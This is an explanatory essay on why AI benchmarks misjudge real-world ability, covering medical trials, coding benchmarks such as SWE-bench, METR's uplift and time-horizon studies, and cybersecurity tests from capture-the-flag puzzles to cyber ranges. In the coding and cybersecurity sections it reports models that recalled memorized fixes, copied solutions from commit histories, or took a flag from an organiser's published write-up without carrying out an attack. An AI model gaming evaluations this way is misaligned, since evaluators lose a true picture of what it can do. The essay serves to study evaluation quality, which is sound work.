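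A model's accuracy also depends on where the images come from. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that 38% of the 2024 models whose developers gave the number of test sites had been tested at only one hospital. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, in some cases because models fit their original data too closely and in others because hospitals use different equipment or record information differently. Public benchmarks don't solve the problem, because they often combine several datasets from the same hospital.

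This conditions error could also develop over time within one hospital. If the radiology department replaces its scanners, a model that passed on the old images may do worse on the new ones, and its published score will not reflect the decline.

A model that reads scans well may still not help radiologists, just as accurate advice from chatbots didn't lead the public to accurate decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists did no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

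### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

Reiter (2026), in *AI for Healthcare*, complains that medical models seem to keep improving with little visible effect on patients' health or costs, and quotes a Stanford report's finding that "evidence of real clinical impact remains limited". To detect such an effect, researchers have to follow patients after treatment and compare them with patients whose clinicians had no AI.

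Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior doctor to consult, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to use the clinics' electronic record system with or without a language model that checked their notes and offered advice as they worked. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

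Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The raw rates are slightly misleading, because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is consistent with the AI having no effect.

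About 98 in 100 patients avoided treatment failure without any help from AI, so even a perfect adviser could have changed the outcome for only about two. The estimated benefit was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If the benefit is real, it would be worthwhile for a tool that costs four cents a visit. Exam scores don't show this limit, because examiners choose questions that candidates might get wrong, while many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does.

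The trial's results on quality of care are closer to the exam results. Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI. However, they judged written notes, and a language model can improve the writing as well as the medicine. Antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient with AI, but both groups prescribed antibiotics correctly about equally often. Clinicians without AI were slightly more likely to identify patients at risk of diabetes.

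The experts examined 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious kind of alert and judged 92% of its outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice completely in only 19.5% of those cases and rejected it in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified. Better models would do little to reduce these unjustified decisions, and a test that scores only the model's advice can't detect them.

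Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the AI had harmed anyone, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms. There were six deaths and 27 hospital admissions across both groups. Detecting a modest difference in events that rare would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

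## Programming: isolated bug fixes and programmers without AI

A trial like the one in Kenya needs a group of people who work without AI, and such programmers are becoming hard to recruit. Evaluators have also moved from asking coding models to write a single function to asking them to repair a real software project. The newer tasks are closer to what programmers do at work, but in most benchmarks a model still works alone and submits one answer for a program to grade.

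### From single functions to whole projects

In 2021 OpenAI released HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems in Python. For each problem, the model gets the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, such as checking whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The model writes the rest, and a program runs the function on inputs with known answers. Programmers seldom get such well-defined tasks. They usually have to find which part of a large body of existing code is causing a problem before they change anything, which HumanEval doesn't test.

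SWE-bench, released in 2023, does. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Someone who finds a bug in a project or wants a new feature opens an issue, which is a written report. A contributor proposes a fix in a pull request, and one of the project's maintainers, the people responsible for it, decides whether to merge the fix into the official code. SWE-bench uses issues that people have already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, an issue becomes a test in these steps:

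1. The researchers take a resolved issue and the pull request that fixed it.
2. They restore the code to its state before the fix.
3. They collect two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes after a correct fix. The other passes both before and after, so it can detect damage to the rest of the project.
4. The model receives the issue and the old code, but not the tests, and writes a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code.
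5. A program runs both sets of tests, and the model succeeds only if every test passes.

Some of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators on a new version. Three software engineers checked each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified in 2024.

### What a single issue leaves out

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that maintainers and contributors may discuss a GitHub issue at length before they agree on a change. They may decide that the fix should cover a related bug, or settle on a name for a new function. The tests in the pull request reflect those decisions, but SWE-bench gives the model only the original issue.

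One task in SWE-bench Verified requires a change to Pylint, a tool for analysing Python code. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three issues in a mathematics library. The task describes only one of them, but a patch fails unless it also fixes the other two. Both sets of tests worked in the original projects, where each only had to check one particular fix.

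The model also can't ask the person who reported the bug for an example, or show a half-finished fix to a colleague. In the set-up described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it doesn't even have internet access, and Epoch, a research group, deletes the project's history from after the issue so that the model can't look up the human fix. Microsoft's researchers kept doctors offline for the same reason in their study of difficult diagnoses, which also made that test less realistic.

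### Broken tests and leaked answers

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the Pylint case. In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description left out, as in the mathematics library.

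These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that models often failed. The flawed ones make up about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If nobody could solve those, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only slightly more than the best model.

Some models had also seen the answers in training. Given a snippet of an issue from the web framework Django, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix. OpenAI found similar memorization in Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't specify, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around a later release. Leaked answers can therefore raise a score while broken tests lower it.

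OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

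A pass rate of 80.3% is possible even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because models can pass some broken tasks. In some, the tests are so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. A model may also guess what an over-strict test requires, or find the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. The 57-point rise probably combines real improvement with some of these effects, in unknown proportions.

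Even with sound tests and no leaks, a model would work alone from a written report and submit one patch that no person reads. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks. This should reduce leaks and bad tests, but the developers would also have to decide whether a model may ask questions or revise its work.

Programmers still turn issues into patches, and using AI to do it may be more common now than when SWE-bench appeared. METR (2026), a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reports that open-source developers increasingly used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex during 2025. A programmer can give one of these agents a whole issue, then read the patch, ask for changes or finish the work by hand. SWE-bench stops once the agent submits its patch. This is mainly a conditions error, because the task is realistic but the grading and the lack of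 feedback aren't.

### Asking maintainers to review the patches

To find out how much the grading matters, METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they would in a normal review, and didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave a reason.

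Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as the best achievable result and scaled the models' results to match, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, a model's merge rate was 24 percentage points below its benchmark score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Some rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code. The last two faults are more serious because they show that a patch can pass every test and still not work.

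METR made some choices that favoured the models. It removed leftover debugging files from their patches and told the maintainers not to object if a patch lacked tests of its own. The review was also less realistic because the maintainers had no automated checks to run, the issues were old, and the maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the benchmark's tests. It checked this on 27 issues and found only one where a valid patch had failed the tests.

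The study graded the agents' work more realistically than the benchmark does, but like the benchmark, it gave them a single attempt and no feedback. This is the most important caveat, because a human contributor usually gets comments and submits a revised version. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems. For both reasons, it doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do.

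A patch that needs two small corrections may have saved a maintainer most of the work, yet it counts as a rejection. To check whether such near misses explained the result, METR also counted as accepted any patch that the maintainers judged more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still only about half their scores on the automated tests, so near misses explain little of the gap. This check doesn't show how quickly the patches would improve after feedback, which METR suggests measuring by comparing how long AI agents and people take to produce a finished patch.

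The study is less informative about trends. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. When METR counted only models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error. All five models are also more than a year old.

### Grading by whether a maintainer would merge

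Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainers' decision. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that models can already write correct code and that tests should now measure whether the code is good. Maintainers set tasks from their own projects and write the grading criteria in advance, so evaluators can grade new models without recruiting reviewers each time.

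For the second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total. Many criteria cover things that aren't in the prompt. For example, if the reported bug also exists in a parallel part of the code, a thorough agent should fix it in both places.

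| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In the October 2026 results, the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from 10 points on the earlier version to 28 on the new one, so the new version separates models better. But Cognition made the tasks larger and the grading criteria stricter, so the lower scores can't show the effect of stricter grading alone.

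The share of patches that maintainers would merge may differ from the 45.5% score. A patch that meets the blocking criteria can still lose marks on the others, so the share that meets them is at least as high as the score and probably higher. The criteria are also fixed, while maintainers' judgments vary. METR found that its reviewers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had merged.

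FrontierCode corrects much of the grading problem but still tests the agent working alone. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an agent that receives one issue and works autonomously in a container, an isolated copy of the software environment. Cognition considers independence part of the skill because users want an agent to work out what they mean without repeated corrections. This is reasonable when a customer delegates a task and leaves. But a good contributor sometimes asks a question before writing anything, and an agent gets no credit for asking when nobody can answer.

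### Programmers who won't work without AI

All these benchmarks test a model by itself. To learn how much AI helps programmers, METR ran an uplift study, an experiment that compares people working with AI to people working without it. According to a summary on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 real issues in large projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each issue whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on issues where they could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and outside experts had expected it to reduce the time by 38% to 39%.

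That trial used the AI tools available from February to June 2025. METR began a larger one in August, with 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they don't trust its result because a growing number of developers had declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
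|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. When METR surveyed the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without, in case METR assigned those issues to be done without AI.

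If developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will underestimate how much time it saves. In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, which cuts the total from 20 hours to 15.2, a saving of 24%. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the measured saving is only 10%. The estimate is probably also lower because the developers who rely most on AI are missing from the trial. METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound.

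That conclusion assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up. In the first trial, they expected AI to save them time, but on average it slowed them down. They could still be right that one task benefits more than another, and the conclusion depends only on that. Some developers may also have declined because METR offered $50 an hour in the second trial, down from $150 in the first.

Some developers also found it hard to report how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. A developer who runs three agents for an hour and finishes three tasks might record an hour for each, although the average was 20 minutes. This would make AI look slower than it is, while subtracting too much waiting time would make it look faster than it is.

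Some developers also said that with AI they produced work of a different quality or chose different kinds of tasks. Time saved is then a poor measure of AI's value, because a developer may have used the time to write more documentation or finished quickly by writing worse code.

METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

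METR chose the task, so nobody could withhold a favourite one. Programmers who refuse to work without AI could also take part. However, the result compares two AI models, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. It also covers only one task, which had a clear measure of success. Researchers can examine records of ordinary AI-assisted work instead, though MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers using AI write much more code without a matching increase in new software releases.

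### Time horizons and the unaided programmer

The unaided programmer also provides the unit for one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. If a person needs time t for a task and the model's horizon is h, its chance of success is

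p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into 0.5. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so the model has a 50% chance of success. The number β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β for each model from its successes and failures.

In the original paper, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds and o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months. It measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can keep working, and a model usually finishes a task much faster than a person does.

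The people who provided the times mostly could not use AI. The paper used 97 tasks from the HCAST set, which take from one minute to 30 hours, and METR discarded attempts by people who used forbidden AI tools. People could use AI on seven research-engineering tasks from another set, RE-Bench. But METR fixed the length of those tasks at eight hours and used people's average score as the pass mark, so AI help may have raised the mark without shortening the recorded time, which would make models look slightly worse. The remaining 66 tasks each take less than a minute, so AI would probably have made little difference.

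These people were also new to the code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix some real issues in METR's own software. One fix took a contractor 81 minutes and a maintainer 5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace two hours of work by an experienced programmer, even one who never uses AI.

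METR could time people again with the tools they now use, but the measured time for each task would then shrink as AI improved. Suppose a model's horizon doubles in a year from 8 to 16 hours of unaided work, while better assistance cuts the time a programmer needs for such tasks from half of the unaided time to a quarter. Measured in assisted time, the horizon would be four hours in both years, and the chart would show no progress even though the unaided horizon had doubled. Once an agent can do a whole task, the human time would be mostly spent writing the request and checking the answer.

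A fixed historical unit avoids this. Engineers still measure engines in horsepower, although few people now work with horses, because the unit doesn't change when the engines do. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says that the choice of convention for timing people could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, but that consistency matters most. The same author considers the rate of growth more important than any one model's horizon.

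A consistent error in the human times changes the horizons but not their growth rate. Under the formula, if every human time were too long by the same factor c, every horizon would be too. On a logarithmic chart, this moves the line up by log c without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the human times entered the calculation, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

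The argument fails if the error depends on the length of the task. For example, if people had secretly used AI on the long tasks but not on the short ones, the slope would be wrong too. Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

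The main difficulty is extending the fixed unit to harder tasks, because someone has to do those tasks without AI. Human times were missing or unreliable for 29% of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, so METR used experts' estimates instead. Most of the longer tasks had no human times, according to METR, so consistent errors in the estimates could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

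*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Programmers who turned down $50 an hour to do their own work without AI may be even less willing to spend weeks on someone else's. Those who agree may be out of practice at working without AI and take longer than a programmer would have in 2024. The new times would then exaggerate the length of the hardest tasks and the time horizons of the newest models.

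Even a perfectly measured time horizon can't be converted directly into a productivity gain or a threshold for automated AI research. Researchers also need to record how long a programmer with AI spends on a task that takes eight hours unaided, including the time spent writing requests, waiting, checking results and fixing the model's mistakes. METR suggests measuring this with screen recordings or coding-tool logs, which could capture how programmers work now.

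## Cybersecurity: capture-the-flag puzzles and real intrusions

Evaluators test AI hacking with capture-the-flag puzzles (CTFs), which people training for security jobs use to practise and compete. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, behind a security flaw, and the player has to exploit the flaw to read it. Anyone can check a submitted flag, but it shows only that the player obtained it, and most puzzles lack the defenders and the many connected machines of a real network.

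### From a puzzle to an intrusion

Most capture-the-flag benchmarks for AI use the Jeopardy format, a set of separate challenges in categories such as cryptography, websites and forensics. In each challenge, the player gets one isolated target and knows that it contains a flaw, because the organisers put it there. Attack-and-defence contests, in which each team protects its own systems while attacking everyone else's, are more realistic but harder to organise and score.

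A penetration test, in which a client pays professionals to attack its systems, is a broader task than a capture-the-flag puzzle. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists its phases: gathering information, scanning for weaknesses, exploiting them, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines and writing a report. Criminals go through many of the same phases when they break into systems.

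| | Capture-the-flag puzzle | Penetration test | Criminal intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One isolated program or machine | Whatever the client agrees to | Any organisation, with the option of trying another |
| Flaws | At least one, guaranteed | Unknown number; testers look for as many as they can | Unknown number; one may be enough |
| Route | Usually ends where it starts | Often crosses several machines | Often crosses several machines |
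| Opposition | None | Security software, sometimes staff | Security software and staff |
| Result | A secret string | A report the client can act on | Money, data or disruption |

*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers on AI hacking agents and the systems used to test them. All but two papers used single machines as targets, and every benchmark was in the Jeopardy style. An agent tested this way never has to combine small weaknesses on different machines or decide which machine to attack first. It also doesn't face the consequences of failure on a real network, where an exploit may work only some of the time and a failed attempt can crash the target and close off that route.

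The puzzles also cover a different mix of tasks from a penetration tester's work. Happe and Cito distinguish security researchers, who take programs apart and write new exploits, from practitioners, who mostly look for badly configured systems and known flaws. Forensics usually goes to other specialists. CTF benchmarks include all of these tasks, so they represent the security field better than they represent penetration testing. The job has also changed, and the OSCP, a well-known certificate for penetration testers, used to focus on writing exploits but now includes more on websites and the software that manages accounts on company networks.

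He and colleagues surveyed 81 papers and concluded that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate what AI can do against real systems. Defences can matter a lot. In one 2025 benchmark from their survey, no agent solved any task in which a firewall filtered requests to a website. The models tested are now old, and a firewall is only one kind of defence.

### What a captured flag proves

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents that found the flag had carried out an attack. They ran six models on 240 puzzles from four benchmarks and recorded every command and its result. A program located where the flag first appeared in each record, and two language models separately judged which step, if any, first exploited the target. A solution counted as genuine if that step came before the flag appeared.

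The agents recovered 1,056 flags. An attack preceded 72.9% of them. For another 10.9%, the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning, and human reviewers confirmed this. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. The results varied widely by benchmark, as these medians for the six models show:

| Benchmark | Runs that recovered a flag | Recovered flags backed by an attack |
|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
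| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

Memorized or copied answers account for only 17 of the unsupported cases, while in 151 the flag was exposed somewhere the agent could read it without an attack. In one of the 17, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to its target, found the organisers' published solution online and took the flag from there. Exposed flags are somewhat realistic, since a real intruder would use a password found in an open file. But they make the score a poor measure of skill at exploiting flaws, which these benchmarks are meant to test.

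When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by an attack, the models' scores fell by 17.4% to 22.6%. The drops were similar but still changed the order of the models, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings (1 would mean no change). With only six models, a few swaps are enough to produce this, so it is weak evidence about any particular pair. Deciding whether an attack backed a flag also involves judgement. Security researchers who rechecked 92 records without seeing the original verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that no attack had been demonstrated.

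The software around a model can matter more than these corrections. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) also used Cybench, which government institutes and Anthropic have used to test models before release. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the puzzles, Claude Opus 4.8 76.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 43.9%. Milner and colleagues tested the same three models and three others on Cybench, and the median for the six was 36%. The two teams used different agent software, and at least some of Milner and colleagues' agents couldn't reach their targets. A bigger budget doesn't explain the higher scores, because Kassianik and colleagues let the models spend less per attempt.

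Safeguards can lower a score too. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its attempts at Cybench and scored zero, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. These results show that the safeguards worked under test conditions, but almost nothing about the models' skill. A criminal could use a different model, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download. It refused nothing and solved 86.4% of the puzzles for $1.45 each.

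### AI agents in contests for people

AI agents now also enter contests designed for people. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report how their company's agent, CAI, performed in five of these contests. They argue that Jeopardy-style contests have become "a solved game" and that organisers should switch to attack-and-defence contests.

Their figures support a weaker claim. In an industrial-systems contest with more than 1,200 teams, CAI led after seven to eight hours and finished sixth. In Cyber Apocalypse, it was 22nd of 8,129 teams after three hours and finished 859th. The company paused the agent in both contests, so the final ranks understate what it could do. But a fast agent collects the easy points first while people pace themselves over several days, so the early ranks are probably too flattering. In the industrial contest, CAI had run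 out of puzzles it could solve before the pause. It finished first only in Neurogrid, where all 155 teams were AI systems.

These results also don't show that people have abandoned the format. Cyber Apocalypse attracted 18,369 participants in 2025. Showing that AI has driven players away, or made organisers change their rules, would take several years of entry figures and accounts from organisers and players. One company's rankings aren't enough, especially when that company sells the agent. The puzzles resemble the AIME mathematics examination more than the gun dogfight, because solving them was never the job itself.

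Attack-and-defence contests do seem to have been harder for AI, at least in 2025. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), a study from the same company, reported that models answered about 70% of security knowledge questions correctly but succeeded in only 20% to 40% of attack-and-defence scenarios. Scores on knowledge questions were therefore a poor guide to how well models performed against an opponent. Much stronger models have appeared since.

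### Why evaluators keep using puzzles

Puzzles isolate skills, so an agent that fails ten cryptography puzzles in a row is obviously weak at cryptography. When an agent fails to take over a simulated company, an evaluator has to search a long record to find out whether it lacked a skill or lost track of its plan. Happe and Cito also cite research in which people applied CTF techniques in professional tests, though, as with dogfighting, skills that carry over for people may not carry over for an AI agent.

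Puzzles are also cheap to run. GPT-5.5 cost Kassianik and colleagues $1.16 per solved puzzle, so evaluators can afford to repeat a test many times and detect small changes. Puzzle results can show the same trends as more realistic tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the model-evaluation company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on small self-contained tasks, longer attack scenarios, and real software and hardware.

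Tasks can show a trend only while scores have room to rise, however, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 small tasks at least once. Published puzzles also leak into training data or turn up in web searches. Milner and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents solved 14.4% of the puzzles in an existing benchmark but 6.3% of those in live competitions. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, since the live puzzles may also have been harder.

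### Real software and bug bounties

Some researchers have replaced invented puzzles with flaws from real programs. Many companies run bug bounties, in which they pay outsiders who report security flaws. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, rebuilt 25 open-source systems and collected 40 flaws for which companies had paid between $10 and $30,485. One of them let a customer delete another customer's project. Each flaw provides three tasks:

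- **Detect:** the agent receives the code and a running copy of the system, and has to find a flaw without being told what it is.
- **Exploit:** the agent receives a description of the flaw and has to demonstrate it.
- **Patch:** the agent receives the description and has to repair the flaw without breaking anything else.

On BountyBench, the best agents of early 2025 succeeded on 12.5% of Detect tasks, 67.5% of Exploit tasks and 90% of Patch tasks, with up to three attempts at each. The scores are out of date, but the gap between Detect and Exploit suggests how much it helps to know which flaw to look for. BountyBench still guarantees that every system contains a flaw, and nobody is defending those systems. A real bounty hunter also has to persuade the company that the report is right, which can take weeks or months of messages.

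Irregular's FrontierCyber directly tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real products. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the challenges labelled easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model succeeded on any of the elite challenges. Below the elite level, the labels are a poor guide to how often these models succeed.

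Much security work is defence, which tests of exploitation don't measure. An attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to find and repair all of them and keep the software working. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on auditing 250 real code repositories into which the researchers had inserted flaws, without any hint about what or where the flaws were. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with successful repairs in 67.1% of single attempts. But the agents knew they were looking for flaws, and they didn't have to notice an attack in progress.

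Investigating an attack seems to require another set of abilities. Kassianik and colleagues gave agents the security logs of a fictional company and asked them what the intruders had done. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's budget raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, whereas a larger budget had raised its success rate on the Cybench puzzles from 76.1% to 86.4%. An evaluator who extrapolated from the puzzles would overestimate how much a larger budget helps with defence.

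### Simulated company networks

To test a whole attack, evaluators build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) moved from public capture-the-flag puzzles to its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that one model later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the range and 3 of 10 on a simulated industrial control system. AISI warned at the time that such results did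 not show how models would perform "against defended enterprise systems".

AISI has since built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive research and has no deliberately planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models were told only to gain administrative control of the research network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $429 and a median time of 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's medians were $168 and 15.4 hours, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it succeeded in all 12 runs. The five hours in that headline are about a third of the model's median time.

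This is a much more realistic test than a puzzle, and it corrects the most obvious omission, since nobody knew in advance which flaws the models would use. Several conditions still made the attack easier than it would be in practice:

- The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an alarm.
- AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation.
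- A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines.
- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which a member of the public can't do.

Other conditions may have made the attack harder. Zero Energy had no old, forgotten systems and no employees to deceive, and real intruders exploit both. No human guided the models, and AISI thinks a larger budget or better agent software could also improve the results. Zorz adds that the network was entirely on the company's premises, although most organisations now use cloud services. The lack of cloud services could bias the result in either direction. The runs are strong evidence that these models can break into a well-secured small network when nobody responds. It is still unknown how far they would get before security staff noticed and shut them out.

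AISI staff also spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of AISI's research platform, and they found and fixed several real ones. This comes closer to a professional security test than any cyber range, because nobody had planted the mistakes. But the staff worked with the models, so the trial doesn't show how much the models would have found alone. Comparing AI agents with professional testers would require both to examine the same network under the same rules, and a client to judge their reports.

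### How attackers use AI

Reports of real attacks describe a different change from the one in the test scores. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. AI was helping attackers work faster, more persistently, on a larger scale and at lower cost. Many combined software written for authorised security tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before.

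Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials had pointed to a surge in the number of flaws software companies were finding and fixing, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two reports may be compatible, because attackers can use AI to exploit old flaws without using the newly discovered ones.

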